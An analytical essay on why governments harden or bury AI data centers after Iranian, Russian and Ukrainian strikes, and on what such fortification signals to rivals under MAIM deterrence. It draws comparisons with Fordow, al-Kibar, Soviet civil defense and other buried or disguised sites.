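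That is a strange place for a $30 billion project if its builders expected an attack. They may have valued the base's air defenses, but a base is also one of an enemy's first targets.

The fighting had paused by October. That month, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and the undersea cables connected to them would be targets if it resumed, according to Connor Martin's article for the Council on Foreign Relations.

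### The strikes in Russia and Ukraine

Russia intensified its attacks on Ukrainian data centers and telecommunications in mid-September. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank, believed Russia was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after setbacks on the battlefield, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine’s digital infrastructure* (2026).

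On September 25 Russian forces damaged a Datagroup data center, but the company kept its services running from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, interrupting the broadcasts of several television channels. Both were inside Kyiv office buildings, the kind of location that advocates of remote siting want to avoid.

Russia's Defense Ministry said the data centers it was striking processed and transmitted intelligence for Ukraine's armed forces, according to Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026). Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026) reports that the ministry similarly justified hitting sites run by Omega Telecom and Kyivstar by saying they supplied soldiers with fast internet.

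Ukraine then attacked Yandex, often called Russia's Google. *Ukraine strikes third Yandex data center, disrupting digital services across Russia* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that drones hit three of the company's six Russian data centers within a week. The first strike, on the night of October 7–8, started a fire at Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, and shut the site down. On October 9 drones damaged part of a data center in the Kaluga region, and that weekend a strike forced a third, at Vladimir, to close completely.

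*Ukraine's Strikes on Yandex Data Centers, Explained* (Benson, 2026) reports that Kyiv called the attacks retaliation for Russian strikes on similar targets. Benson also describes the Yandex strikes as part of a longer Ukrainian campaign against infrastructure that large Russian businesses depend on.

By October 14 drones had also attacked a large data center that Sberbank, Russia's biggest bank, was building in the Saratov region. Euronews' *Ukraine hits Russian data centres in blow to Moscow's AI capabilities* (2026) reports another strike on a server farm of the social network VKontakte, and persistent failures in payments, navigation and cloud services. Later in October drones hit data centers of the Federal Tax Service.

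*Russia Maps Out New Data Center Plans* (Trapnell, 2026) cites a Moscow Times estimate that the sites hit in October held about 11% of Russia's data center capacity. Yandex said on November 10 that it had restored access to about 97%, presumably of customers' data, and had permanently lost the rest.

The fate of Yandex's AI hardware is less clear. The company trains language models on three supercomputers, two of which were reportedly at Sasovo. A week after the first strike, specialists interviewed for Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) thought all three had probably suffered serious damage. They feared that cooling systems had drawn soot into the electronics and that replacing ruined Nvidia chips could take years.

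On October 26 Yandex said that all three machines were undamaged and that it had moved them. *Yandex Supercomputers Unscathed After Ukrainian Strikes, Company Says* (The Moscow Times, 2026) describes the new locations as more secure, though the computers were not yet back online. Yandex's statement is weak evidence about the damage, because the company would want to reassure its customers and might also want to discourage further attacks, but Yandex had seen the machines and the specialists had not.

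If Yandex is right, Ukraine's drones burned buildings without destroying the computers that matter most for AI. A source close to the company told Forbes Russia that its three supercomputers do not depend on one another, according to Meduza's *Yandex moves all three of its supercomputers to new site* (2026). Yandex could therefore restart them separately. Moving the computers from a gigawatt campus would be far harder, because the owner would need another site with as much power and cooling.

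### The Emirati redesign

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after the first Iranian attacks, according to Reuters's sources. The original plan put all 5 gigawatts on one 26-square-kilometer campus in Abu Dhabi. Four of the six sources said in September that the project would now probably become a network of data centers dispersed across the country. Officials are also considering hardening.

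Three sources said the redesign already includes drone and missile interceptors and jamming equipment. Another source thought blast-resistant concrete and additional backup power and cooling were likely. Officials are still considering whether to put some data centers underground and, according to two sources, whether to use sites inside mountains for the most sensitive data, such as the military's. Most of the country is flat desert, but it has mountains in the north and northeast.

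Officials have not announced a decision on these changes. Reuters could not establish how close they were to a final plan, or how the changes would affect cost and timing. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, said work was progressing as planned and that the project's details were under continuous review for security and resilience. The first gigawatt will probably stay at its original site, with some added protection against air attack.

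The public version of the plan had not changed by late October. EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, was still describing a 5-gigawatt campus in Abu Dhabi, with the first 200 megawatts due to start operating in 2026. Officials may not have settled on the redesign, or they may see no reason to describe it while Iran still threatens the site.

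Warner (2026) reports in *UAE infrastructure moves underground* that the Emirates may bury parts of Dubai's new main airport, as well as data centers, to guard against future attacks. An airport cannot produce superintelligence, so a government that wants to protect both in the same way is probably worried about missiles and drones.

### What Russia has decided and what it is discussing

In late October Russia's digital ministry approved recommendations for protecting data centers from drones. According to The Insider's *Russian government urges strategic data centers to move underground* (2026), the ministry advises owners of existing sites to make them harder to see from the air and surround them with layered defenses. It recommends that strategically important data centers still under construction go underground or into bunkers. Operators had already begun hanging anti-drone nets, and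 the new measures could raise their prices by up to 10%.

An industry task force under the ministry sorted critical data centers into three categories.

| Category | Which data centers it covers |
|---|---|
| K1 | Strategic sites whose damage would disrupt government functions for at least an hour |
| K2 | Sites that support economically or socially important systems in a region or industry |
| K3 | Company sites whose failure would mainly hurt the company |

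These categories are good evidence of motive. The ministry ranks data centers by how much their loss would damage public services, not by computing power. A modest server hall that handles tax records could be K1, while a company's AI supercomputer might be only K3. A government trying to protect a breakout project would presumably rank them differently, though it could also keep the project secret and leave it off the list.

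Rostelecom, Russia's largest internet provider, plans to build underground data centers and is discussing a joint one with the mining company Nornickel, according to anonymous sources cited in Meduza's *Russian telecom giant Rostelecom to build underground data centers* (2026). A Rostelecom source described building underground as the third level of protection, used only after the company has copied data to a backup site and spread its computing over several places. Sources said burial could protect against drones and some missiles.

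The order makes sense for an owner that mainly wants to stay in business. Backups are cheap, and Datagroup's backups got the company through a direct hit. Eldar Murtazin, an analyst at Mobile Research Group whom Trapnell cites, estimates that converting an old mine would cost two to five times as much as building an ordinary surface site. Owners would have to pump out groundwater and find staff willing to work there. Brookings adds that even reinforced or underground sites may not withstand sustained swarms of cheap drones or attacks on their power supply.

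Russian officials still like the idea of putting data centers in mines. The digital minister, Maksut Shadayev, said that data centers "need to dig in" and that the government would rather see them go underground than abroad. The governor of Kemerovo, a coal region in Siberia, has offered its abandoned mines, which he says would provide natural cooling as well as protection.

President Putin has ordered a plan, due by the end of 2026, for new data centers in Kemerovo and Yakutia, both thousands of kilometers from Ukraine. Electricity may be at least as important a reason for the order as the October strikes, because power is running short around Moscow and coal regions can supply it. The order followed a trip that Putin made to Vladivostok in September, before Ukraine hit Yandex.

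The Siberian plan would protect data centers by putting them far from the enemy, whereas MAIM's supporters want data centers far from people. Kemerovo has several large cities, so a data center there could be hard for Ukraine to reach and still be close to many people.

*Putin says Russian companies can now use foreign data centers* (Hale, 2026) reported in early November that Russia is also loosening its restrictions on where companies keep their data. This fits poorly with Shadayev's preference for mines, and a state hiding a decisive technology would be unlikely to send the work abroad. Ordinary companies that need a working server soon might welcome the change.

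| Owner or government | Decided or done | Reported or proposed |
|---|---|---|
| UAE and G42 | Construction of the first gigawatt in Abu Dhabi | Dispersal of the rest, air defenses, stronger concrete, some burial, mountain sites for military data |
| Russian government | Approval of protection recommendations, permission to use foreign data centers, an order to plan new sites in coal regions | Data centers in former mines |
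| Yandex | Removal of three supercomputers to new sites | Their return to service, still pending in late October |
| Rostelecom | No public announcement | Underground data centers, one perhaps with Nornickel |

### What the owners' motives were

In both the Emirates and Russia, the attacks came before the turn to hardening. The Emirates had planned one enormous campus beside an air base, and the review started after Iran began firing. Russia's ministry approved its recommendations less than three weeks after the first strike on Yandex. A breakout project would have had reason to harden earlier, because its owner would expect rivals to interfere. An ambitious government could still use a war as cover for protection it wanted anyway, but the attacks are enough to explain both cases.

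Russia is the more useful test because its stated plans look more like the alarming compound in the desert than anything the United States or China has publicly proposed to build. A law that took effect in September made sovereign AI a national goal. *Russia wants to camouflage its data centers to stop them being bombed* (Cawley, 2026) reports that the government now wants to put strategic data centers underground and make existing ones harder to see. The president has personally ordered new sites in distant regions.

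Yet few people would conclude that Russia is about to reach superintelligence first, because it lacks the means. According to Martin, a Kremlin-aligned university puts the country as much as three to five years behind the United States and China. Even Kremlin spokesman Dmitry Peskov said in July that Russia "cannot compete with the leading American language models," though he hoped to narrow the gap.

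An analyst who treated burial as a sign of breakout would now have to suspect Rostelecom. The judgment that Russia is not attempting a breakout is based on its shortage of chips and engineers, and has almost nothing to do with how it builds its data centers. The United States and China do have the chips, so capability cannot rule out a breakout there, and hardening remains ambiguous. But hardening is less unusual than it was, which should make it weaker evidence of a breakout.

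The attacks themselves also do not test MAIM. Iran and Russia said they were hitting military support, and Ukraine said it was retaliating. Damage to Russian AI was a side effect, if it happened at all. Ukraine's strike on the unfinished Sberbank site is weak evidence of an attempt to hit a project before its shield was ready. The strike came before the ministry recommended burial, and an attacker that wants to hurt an economy has reason enough to hit an expensive building site.

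The attackers were also already at war with the countries they struck, or with those countries' allies, so they had much less to lose by attacking a data center than China or the United States would have in peacetime. The strikes therefore give American and Chinese owners less reason to harden their data centers than they give owners in the Gulf.

The Emirati campus links the Iranian threat to the American rivalry with China. Its chips are American, OpenAI is a partner, and the Emirates agreed to cut AI ties with China to get the technology. Chinese analysts might therefore see protection for Stargate UAE as protection for American computing power. Beijing could not distinguish concrete meant to stop Iranian drones from concrete meant to keep China out, and the concrete would help slightly with both.

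The proposed mountain sites also complicate the innocent explanation. Moving military data out of commercial buildings makes legal sense, but the deepest sites would then be the military ones. A rival that learned of this would have good reason to assume that anything inside a mountain served the armed forces, even if it held only records. That suspicion is easier to hold because Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan, who chairs and controls G42, is also the country's national security adviser. Military use would not by itself imply a breakout project, since every modern army stores data.

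Neither Reuters nor the Russian outlets covering these plans quote any government that calls the hardening itself threatening. Iran threatened Stargate UAE five months before Reuters reported the redesign, so the threat cannot have been a reaction to it. The lack of quoted objections is only weak evidence that hardening reassures anyone, because nobody seriously suspects the Emirates or Russia of being close to superintelligence, and a worried government might say nothing in public. The clearest American reaction in the Reuters story came from Daniel Benaim, a former State Department official responsible for the Arabian Peninsula, who called changes to harden critical infrastructure "vitally necessary."

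## How rivals read buried and remote sites in earlier disputes

No government seems to have buried a gigawatt data center yet, so the closest evidence of how a rival would react comes from older disputes in which a state dug into a mountain or built in an empty valley and foreign governments had to work out why. Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Fordow is the most useful case because inspectors entered it, Iranian documents about it later came to light, and the United States eventually bombed it.

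### Fordow

Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Centrifuges, fast-spinning cylinders linked in groups called cascades, raise that share. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while weapons use about 90%. The same centrifuges can produce both, so rivals face much the same problem with an enrichment plant as with a data center that could be running chatbots or training a superintelligence.

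Iran's first large plant, at Natanz, was also underground and begun in secret. After outsiders exposed it in 2002, Iran declared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog, whose inspectors then kept track of its uranium. In the White House's *Background Briefing by Senior Administration Officials on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009), a senior American official said that Iran could not make bomb material at Natanz without inspectors noticing, so it would need a second, secret plant if it wanted that option. American, British and French intelligence went looking for one and found it in tunnels on a Revolutionary Guard base about 20 kilometers north of the city of Qom.

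Western intelligence agencies watched Iran's buried enrichment site at Fordow for several years. On September 21, 2009, Iran sent the IAEA a short letter disclosing a new pilot plant. American officials believed Iran had learned that the site was no longer secret. Four days later, President Obama, France's President Sarkozy and Britain's Prime Minister Brown announced the site to the world.

Iran said it built the site because it feared attack. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2009) quotes a letter of October 28 in which Iran wrote that growing military threats had led it to set up "contingency centers" for various organizations. Natanz was among the threatened targets, so Iran's atomic energy organization asked for one of the centers to keep enrichment going if an attack came. Defenders of hardening make the same argument for data centers. The threat to Iran was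 real. Israel bombed a suspected reactor in Syria in September 2007, around the time Iran said it had chosen the site.

When Obama announced the site a month before that letter, he said its "size and configuration" did not fit a peaceful program, according to the White House's *Obama, Sarkozy, and Brown on Iranian Nuclear Facility* (2009). The size argument can be checked with arithmetic. IAEA inspectors who visited in late October found a plant designed for about 3,000 centrifuges. Specialists measure enrichment in separative work units, and Barzashka's *Calculating the Capacity of Fordow* estimates from IAEA data that each Iranian centrifuge was producing 0.44 units a year. At that rate, Fordow would produce about 1,300 units a year.

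| Job | Rough amount of enrichment needed | Time at Fordow |
|---|---|---|
| One year's fuel for a large power reactor | 100,000 units | More than 70 years |
| One bomb's worth, starting from natural uranium | 5,000 units | Nearly 4 years |
| One bomb's worth, starting from reactor-grade uranium | 1,700 units | A little over a year |

Fordow was unsuitable as a fuel plant but useful for a state that already had some low-enriched uranium, as Iran did. The American briefer described it as the right size for "a bomb or two a year".

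The argument was weaker than it sounded, because Natanz then had only about 8,700 centrifuges installed, also far too few to fuel a reactor. The US government's *Q&A on the Qom Enrichment Facility* contrasts Fordow with the 54,000 centrifuges planned for Natanz, but even those would have fallen well short at the rate used by Barzashka, an analyst at the Federation of American Scientists. Barzashka concluded that Fordow was also a poor size for a bomb program and might be one of several planned plants. A rival group, the Institute for Science and International Security, calculated that Fordow could make up to twice as much weapon-grade uranium, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed* (2009). A small backup plant could also have preserved Iran's skills and some of its production, even if it could not supply a reactor.

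American intelligence agencies were more careful than the president. In the same question-and-answer document, they wrote that the plant could serve for centrifuge research or for making weapon-grade uranium. They still judged that Iran had stopped its nuclear weapons program in 2003. They worried about what Iran could later choose to do with the plant, and a hardened data center that serves ordinary customers today raises a similar worry.

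### What secrecy added

In 2003 Iran promised to tell the IAEA about any new nuclear plant as soon as it decided to build one. It renounced that promise in March 2007, but the IAEA held that Iran could not do so on its own. Even by Iran's own dates, it kept its Fordow enrichment plant secret for about two years after it should have declared it. Those dates were also doubtful. Iran said work on the enrichment plant began in the second half of 2007, but commercial satellite images showed construction between 2002 and 2004 and again from 2006.

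Inspectors confirmed in October that the plant matched the design information Iran had just given them. They still wanted to interview the project manager and see the original drawings to learn why Iran had built it. The IAEA added that the disclosure reduced its confidence that Iran had no other undeclared sites. The hidden plant also made the rest of the program more suspect, including the parts inspectors could see.

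The US government's *Public Points for Qom Disclosure* mentions the tunnels and the military base, but gives far more space to concealment, broken obligations and the plant's small size. According to the document, only the most senior officials within Iran's atomic energy organization knew about the site, which would be odd for a civilian backup. Nobody seems to have treated the plant's distance from a city as evidence of whether it was civilian or military.

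A reporter at the White House briefing asked why Washington had waited until the plant was nearly complete, when it would be harder to get rid of. The official replied that at an early stage "a facility like this could have multiple uses", so they had waited until the equipment left no doubt. Anyone trying to judge a buried data center in time would face the same serious problem, because an excavation looks much the same whatever will go inside it. By the time observers can tell its purpose from the equipment, the site is already protected by rock.

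### What inspectors saw, and what the archive added

The best evidence of Fordow's purpose came from inside the plant. *The Fordow Enrichment Plant, aka Al Ghadir* (Albright, Pabian and Stricker, 2019) describes what inspectors found in the two centrifuge halls. The piping in one hall suited low enrichment, as Iran had declared, but in the other, workers were tearing out the pipes and cutting away rock to enlarge the area where uranium enters the machines. Iran said it had forgotten to paint the ceiling and needed bigger heating ovens. Two weeks later, all the pipework in that hall was gone.

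The hall's size led some inspectors to suspect that Iran had designed it to enrich uranium from 20% to weapon grade and was hastily rebuilding it for an acceptable purpose. Natural uranium comes in large tanks, which would not have fit in the original hall. Highly enriched uranium has to be kept in small containers, because too much of it in one place can start a chain reaction. Albright and colleagues find this inference convincing but acknowledge that some evidence contradicts it and that not everyone accepts it.

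In 2018 Israel seized a large archive of Iranian nuclear documents. According to Albright and colleagues, the documents show that the Fordow plant began under the Amad Plan, Iran's program in the early 2000s to build five nuclear weapons, and that it was designed to produce enough weapon-grade uranium for at least one or two bombs a year. A photograph in the archive shows the support buildings under construction by 2004. The archive does not show what Iran intended after it cut back the Amad Plan in 2003, and Iran still denies that the plant was ever meant for weapons. Some caution is sensible because Albright's institute had argued for years that Fordow was a weapons plant, and Israel chose which documents to release. But the satellite dates and the inspectors' observations are consistent with this account.

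Western governments were therefore probably right about Fordow's origins, and Iran's stated fear of attack was probably genuine too. A state that wants the option of a bomb has more reason than most to expect an attack, so the two motives are compatible. A government that says it hardened a data center against drones or missiles could likewise be telling the truth without telling its rival anything about what the computers are for.

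### The strike of June 2025

Nobody attacked Fordow while it was unfinished. The window for attack described earlier closed, and Iran's rivals turned to inspections, sanctions and negotiation. Under a 2015 agreement, Iran kept centrifuges at Fordow but stopped enriching uranium there. The United States left the agreement in 2018, and Iran resumed enrichment at the site the next year. It later enriched uranium there to 60%, a short technical step from weapon grade.

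Meanwhile the United States worked on a way to penetrate the rock. Lopez (2025), in *'Historically successful' strike on Iranian nuclear site*, reports General Dan Caine's account. Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that in 2009 an officer at the Defense Threat Reduction Agency, which studies underground targets, was assigned to study the site. The officer and a colleague spent 15 years on it. They realized that no existing American weapon could reach the centrifuges, and worked with industry on the GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb.

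Early on June 22, 2025, local time, B-2 bombers dropped a dozen bunker-busting bombs on Fordow and two on another target. Israel had already spent more than a week attacking Iran's defenses. At the press conference recorded in the Department of Defense's *Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth and Chairman of the Joint Chiefs* (2025), a reporter pointed out that American intelligence had concluded in March that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon, and asked what had changed. Hegseth replied that the president had reviewed all the information and decided the program was a threat. A protected plant, a large stock of nearly weapon-grade uranium and years of distrust were enough for the United States to attack without proof of a weapons project.

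The case of Iran's buried site supports both sides of the argument over hardening. Burial protected the site for about 15 years, since a surface building would have been far easier to destroy, but not permanently. The protection helped persuade the United States to develop the bomb later used against the site. Iran also had no nuclear weapons, so the attackers risked much less than China or the United States would by striking each other.

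Inspections did not prevent the bombing of Natanz and Fordow either. Both sites were under IAEA inspection at the time, and the world knew from the inspectors' measurements how much uranium enriched to 60% Iran held. Inspection gives rivals facts in place of guesses, but they may find those facts alarming.

It is still unclear how much the US strike on Iran's nuclear sites achieved. Hegseth called it "a resounding success", but a leaked preliminary assessment suggested that the sites might not have been fully destroyed, according to Watkins (2025), *Pentagon details US strike on Iran nuclear sites as Pete Hegseth attacks the press*. The strike certainly deprived outsiders of most of their knowledge of Iran's nuclear program. According to the Arms Control Association's *Is There a Way to Rebuild IAEA Safeguards in Iran?*, the IAEA carried out hundreds of inspections in Iran each year before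 June 2025. Since then, Iran has refused access to every bombed site. The IAEA is supposed to check near-weapon-grade uranium monthly, but it has been unable to verify Iran's 440.9 kilograms of it since the attack, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed while it is under threat* (2026). IAEA director general Rafael Grossi has said that this could be enough for as many as 10 bombs.

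Iran declared another enrichment site at Isfahan on June 12, 2025, and inspectors planned to visit it the next day, when Israel's bombing began. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it contained nuclear material. Satellites show activity at Fordow, but the IAEA cannot confirm its purpose without going inside, according to WDEF's *UN nuclear watchdog says it's unable to verify whether Iran has suspended all uranium enrichment*. Iran Watch argues that if Iran rushes to build a bomb, it now makes more sense to do so at small, undeclared sites that are easier to hide.

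Iran now says talks on monitoring cannot proceed while the United States threatens more attacks. This is a warning for supporters of MAIM, because a state that lost a data center to a missile might likewise expel inspectors and hide the next one. A gigawatt site would, however, be much harder to hide than a few thousand centrifuges.

### Soviet civil defense

In the 1970s American analysts argued about a much larger protection effort, the Soviet civil defense program. The Soviet Union was building shelters for its leaders and essential workers and planning to evacuate its cities in a nuclear crisis. According to the CIA, Soviet citizens were taking their sixth mandatory civil defense course since 1955, and the subject was required in schools. Soviet officials presented all this as ordinary protection of the population.

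Some Americans thought the Soviet Union was preparing to fight and win a nuclear war. The historian Richard Pipes made the best-known case for this view in 1977. A May 1977 study, summarized in The Black Vault's *Cold War Preparation and Survival*, noted a marked increase in preparations since the arms agreements of 1972 and concluded that the Soviets wanted to defeat the American strategy of "assured destruction". The timing mattered because shelters and evacuation looked like a way to get some of the protection that the ABM Treaty had just ruled out.

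The CIA's *Civil Defense Overview Report Summary* describes two views of Soviet civil defense. Some feared that a Soviet Union able to protect its people could coerce the United States, because in a crisis Americans would lose confidence and Soviet leaders would take more risks. Others thought shelters made so little difference compared with the destruction of a nuclear exchange that nobody would consider them in a crisis.

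*The Effects of Nuclear War*, a study from Congress's Office of Technology Assessment, summarizes a more cautious assessment that the CIA published in July 1978. The CIA found a nationwide Soviet civil defense program under military control. It listed several motives, including a long tradition of homeland defense, a wish to convince adversaries that they could not defeat the Soviet Union, and the need to keep supplying a war after a nuclear attack. Although some of these motives concerned fighting a war, the CIA did not believe that the existing program would embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack.

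The agency's reasoning depended on how well the protection would work. A declassified intelligence summary in the National Security Archive, apparently from 1977, estimated that more than 50 million Soviet citizens would die if the country had less than a day to prepare. With more than a week, the estimate was 5 to 10 million. Even then, the Soviet Union could not prevent massive industrial damage or the breakdown of its economy, and its leaders could not be confident of the protection they had.

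These figures also mean that the program depended on emptying the cities days before an attack. Soviet plans put evacuees' shelters at least 40 kilometers away. American satellites would almost certainly have seen tens of millions of people leaving, so the evacuation, the most effective part of the program, would have warned the United States. A hardened data center gives no such warning because its protection is always in place.

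Soviet leaders seem to have had little faith in surviving a nuclear war. The Black Vault reproduces the recollections of General Danilevich, a Soviet war planner, about a study presented to Leonid Brezhnev and other leaders in the early 1970s. It predicted 80 million Soviet dead and the loss of 85% of industry. During the accompanying exercise, Brezhnev was "visibly terrified" and needed reassurance that the launch was not real. This is one officer's memory, and he also said that planners later artificially reduced the predicted destruction, so later leaders may have seen lower estimates. But his account fits the CIA's reading better than the idea that Moscow expected to win.

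Governments can judge the same protective measure differently depending on who builds it. In November 1978, while Americans worried about Soviet shelters, Radio Moscow told Chinese listeners that deep tunnels could never protect China's masses from nuclear bombs. Switzerland, which had required shelter places in new buildings since the 1960s, eventually had them for almost its whole population, and nobody accused it of planning a nuclear war, because it had no nuclear weapons. Americans were suspicious of Soviet civil defense because the Soviet Union also had thousands of warheads.

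### A disguised reactor in Syria

Unlike Fordow and the Soviet shelters, which were at least partly underground, Syria's reactor at al-Kibar stood on the surface in a desert valley near the Euphrates. Syria relied on disguise and had declared no nuclear purpose for the building. After Israeli jets destroyed it on September 6, 2007, President Bashar al-Assad described it as an unused military building.

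In April 2008, American intelligence officials showed Congress and reporters photographs taken inside the Syrian reactor building during construction. The top of the reactor closely resembled that of North Korea's plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon. The officials said Syria had later added thin outer walls and a new roof, so that the building no longer had Yongbyon's outline from the air. The reactor was not set up to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research, so its most likely purpose was to produce plutonium.

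Israel and the United States drew different conclusions from much the same evidence. American officials had high confidence that the building was a reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons program, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium from the fuel. President George W. Bush later wrote that this was why he had refused Israel's request to bomb it. Israel, which was much closer and felt more threatened, attacked before the reactor could start.

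Syria then cleared away the wreckage and put up a new building, which made the site more suspicious. IAEA inspectors visited in 2008 and found particles of processed uranium, which Syria said came from Israeli munitions. *Safeguards frustration*, a November 2009 World Nuclear News article, reported that Syria was ignoring the agency's questions. The IAEA concluded in 2011 that the destroyed building was very likely an undeclared reactor. In 2025, after Assad's fall, it reported finding uranium particles at a related site.

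Al-Kibar had few visible defenses. Heavy protection would have drawn attention to it, though skeptics at first argued that a real reactor would have been better defended. An ordinary-looking building can hide a secret project better than a fortress can, and a rival that mainly looks for hardened sites would miss such a building. Remote siting also makes an attack easier, and Al-Kibar stood in the desert with no city nearby. A few fighter jets with conventional bombs were enough, and Israel's silence afterward allowed Assad to avoid retaliating.

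### Yamantau

In the late 1970s Soviet workers began tunneling under Yamantau, a mountain in the southern Urals, and Russia kept digging after the Cold War. Russian officials gave shifting explanations, including a mine, a storage site and a shelter for leaders. In 1997 Congress wrote into a defense law that the complex's purpose was unknown, that it appeared able to survive a nuclear war and that it seemed to exceed reasonable defense needs. Around the same time, the head of US Strategic Command said the United States had no clue what Russia was doing there.

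Outsiders still have no confirmed explanation of the Russian bunker's purpose. Most guess that it is a wartime command post, like the one the United States has inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado. The uncertainty caused complaints in Washington but no crisis, probably because Russia already had thousands of nuclear warheads and one more bunker changed little.

### What rivals' suspicion followed

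The next table also includes Natanz and a site at Kumchang-ri in North Korea. In 1998, American intelligence suspected that a large tunnel complex at Kumchang-ri would house a secret reactor. In May 1999, North Korea let American inspectors in, and they found empty tunnels that were unsuitable for a reactor.

| Site or program | Buried? | Kept secret? | Did its capacity fit the stated use? | What came out later |
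|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natanz | Yes | Until 2002, then inspected | As planned, yes; at the centrifuges' actual output, no | Enriched uranium under inspection until June 2025 |
| Fordow | Deeply | Until 2009, then inspected | No, as a fuel plant; possibly, as a small backup | Probably designed for weapon-grade uranium |
| Soviet civil defense | Partly | Partly | Roughly | Leaders seem to have doubted that it would work |
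| Al-Kibar | Mostly not | Yes, and disguised | No | Very likely a plutonium reactor |
| Yamantau | Deeply | Largely | Unknown | Nothing conclusive |
| Kumchang-ri | Yes | Yes | Unknown | Empty tunnels |

Suspicion of these sites depended on more than burial. Natanz and Fordow make the clearest comparison, because Iran buried both plants and put the same type of centrifuge in them. In 2009 American officials were comfortable describing what went on at Natanz but were alarmed by Fordow, which differed mainly in being secret and small. The building at Al-Kibar aroused intense suspicion though it was barely buried, and Switzerland has built many underground shelters without arousing any.

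Secrecy combined with capacity that does not fit the stated use is a better guide to a site's purpose. Both were present at Fordow and al-Kibar, the two sites where rivals' fears turned out to be largely right. Rivals saw secrecy and burial at Kumchang-ri and Yamantau but could not judge capacity. They were wrong about Kumchang-ri and never determined what Yamantau was for. The mismatch seems to have been more informative than the secrecy, since plenty of harmless military sites are secret.

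Rivals' existing beliefs about the builder also affected how they read a site. Iran had hidden Natanz before it hid Fordow, and North Korea had a plutonium program before it dug at Kumchang-ri. Soviet writers likewise treated McNamara's promise to spare cities as one more sign of an American plan to strike first. A rival would bring similar grievances to its reading of a hardened data center in China or the United States.

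Burial limited what rivals could do once they were suspicious. Israel destroyed al-Kibar within months of seeing the photographs, while the United States needed a new bomb to reach Fordow. Burial may also have worried officials more than they admitted. When Obama, Sarkozy and Brown revealed Fordow publicly, they needed to show that Iran had broken rules, and no rule forbids building underground. They could make a stronger legal case from the site's secrecy and size, whatever had first drawn analysts' attention.

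These few cases cannot settle much, because historians remember them for having become disputes. They leave out buried sites that rivals saw and dismissed, and sites that nobody found. An ideal test would count how many of all the large tunnels that satellites photographed alarmed a rival. Intelligence agencies may have a list of those tunnels, but outsiders do not. The superpowers' missile silos suggest that states commonly bury sites openly for a known purpose, usually without drawing accusations.

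Nuclear programs, unlike AI, also depend on a material that inspectors can weigh. Inspectors found uranium particles at al-Kibar nine months after the bombing, and a swab can show how far a plant has enriched its uranium. A training run leaves no such residue in the building. Experts in 2009 also knew roughly how many centrifuges it took to supply a reactor and how many to make a bomb, so a plant with 3,000 of them looked suspicious. Nobody knows how much computing power superintelligence would take, so analysts could not tell whether a data center was the right size to build it.

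## Whether hardening could shield a breakout project

Opponents of fortification fear that a state could build superintelligence behind a shield its rivals cannot break. But if the state could not finish the shield in time, or if its project would survive a strike without one, a rival that spots the excavation has lost little of its power to interfere, though it may have learned something about the state's intentions.

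### What burial would cost

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think burying a frontier data center would be impractical. They estimate that building one deep underground would take three to five times as long as building on the surface, and that the total cost would reach several hundred billion dollars. They also expect it to be hard to cool and to expand later. All three support MAIM, which works only if data centers stay exposed, so their case is stronger if burial is impractical.

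The $300 billion estimate is more believable for a 5-gigawatt campus than for a one-gigawatt site. In Norway, a surface site with 92 megawatts of computing equipment will cost about $3.5 billion, according to Epoch AI's *Microsoft Narvik Norway*, and one with 42 megawatts cost about $1.6 billion, according to Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Norway*. Both work out to roughly $38 billion per gigawatt. At that price, $300 billion would be about eight times the cost of a one-gigawatt surface site but less than twice the cost of a 5-gigawatt one. Chips make up much of the total and cost the same in a cavern, so an eightfold markup seems too high unless the digging went very badly.

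The delay is probably a bigger obstacle than the cost. The Carnegie Endowment (2026), a Washington think tank, modeled data center finances and found that how soon a site gets power affects its returns more than energy prices or tax breaks do. Opening a year late would cost a 100-megawatt American data center more than $500 million over its lifetime. If losses grow in proportion to both size and delay, a gigawatt site that opened three years late would lose over $15 billion, about 40% of what it would cost to build on the surface. Few commercial owners would accept that without a serious threat of attack.

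A government seeking dominance might accept the lost revenue, but the delay would be a serious problem. If a surface site takes two years to build, MAIM's proponents estimate that a buried one would take six to ten, and a rival building on the surface could train several generations of models in the meantime. Burying the main site therefore suits an owner that is not in a hurry, but not a breakout project, which by definition is trying to finish ahead of its rivals.

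Thicker walls, nets and air defenses are much quicker to add. They help against drones but, according to MAIM's proponents, not against hypersonic missiles. So the defenses a state could finish quickly work best against weak attackers, while those that might hold off a superpower take the longest to build.

### A working data center inside a mountain

Some companies run data centers underground. One of the larger ones, Lefdal, is in a former olivine mine on Norway's west coast. It opened in 2017 and lies 150 meters inside a mountain, according to ABB, an engineering company whose equipment it uses. Capacity Media's *Data Centre of the Month* describes a rock cavern with 14 "streets" of servers off a 300-meter avenue. That level has 80 megawatts of capacity, and the operator expects to add another 80 within two to three years.

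Eighty megawatts is small next to the largest surface sites. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* gives estimates of about 295 megawatts for the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, and 751 for the site Amazon built for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana. A gigawatt campus would need about a dozen caverns like Lefdal's. Miners had also already dug much of Lefdal's space, while a state starting with solid rock would have to dig all of it.

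Modern AI hardware does not in itself prevent hardening. Racks that draw more than 100 kilowatts need liquid cooling, and Lefdal can already support 300 kilowatts per rack, according to the news site BeBeez. Sigma2, the state-owned company that provides Norwegian scientists with computing, keeps a supercomputer there.

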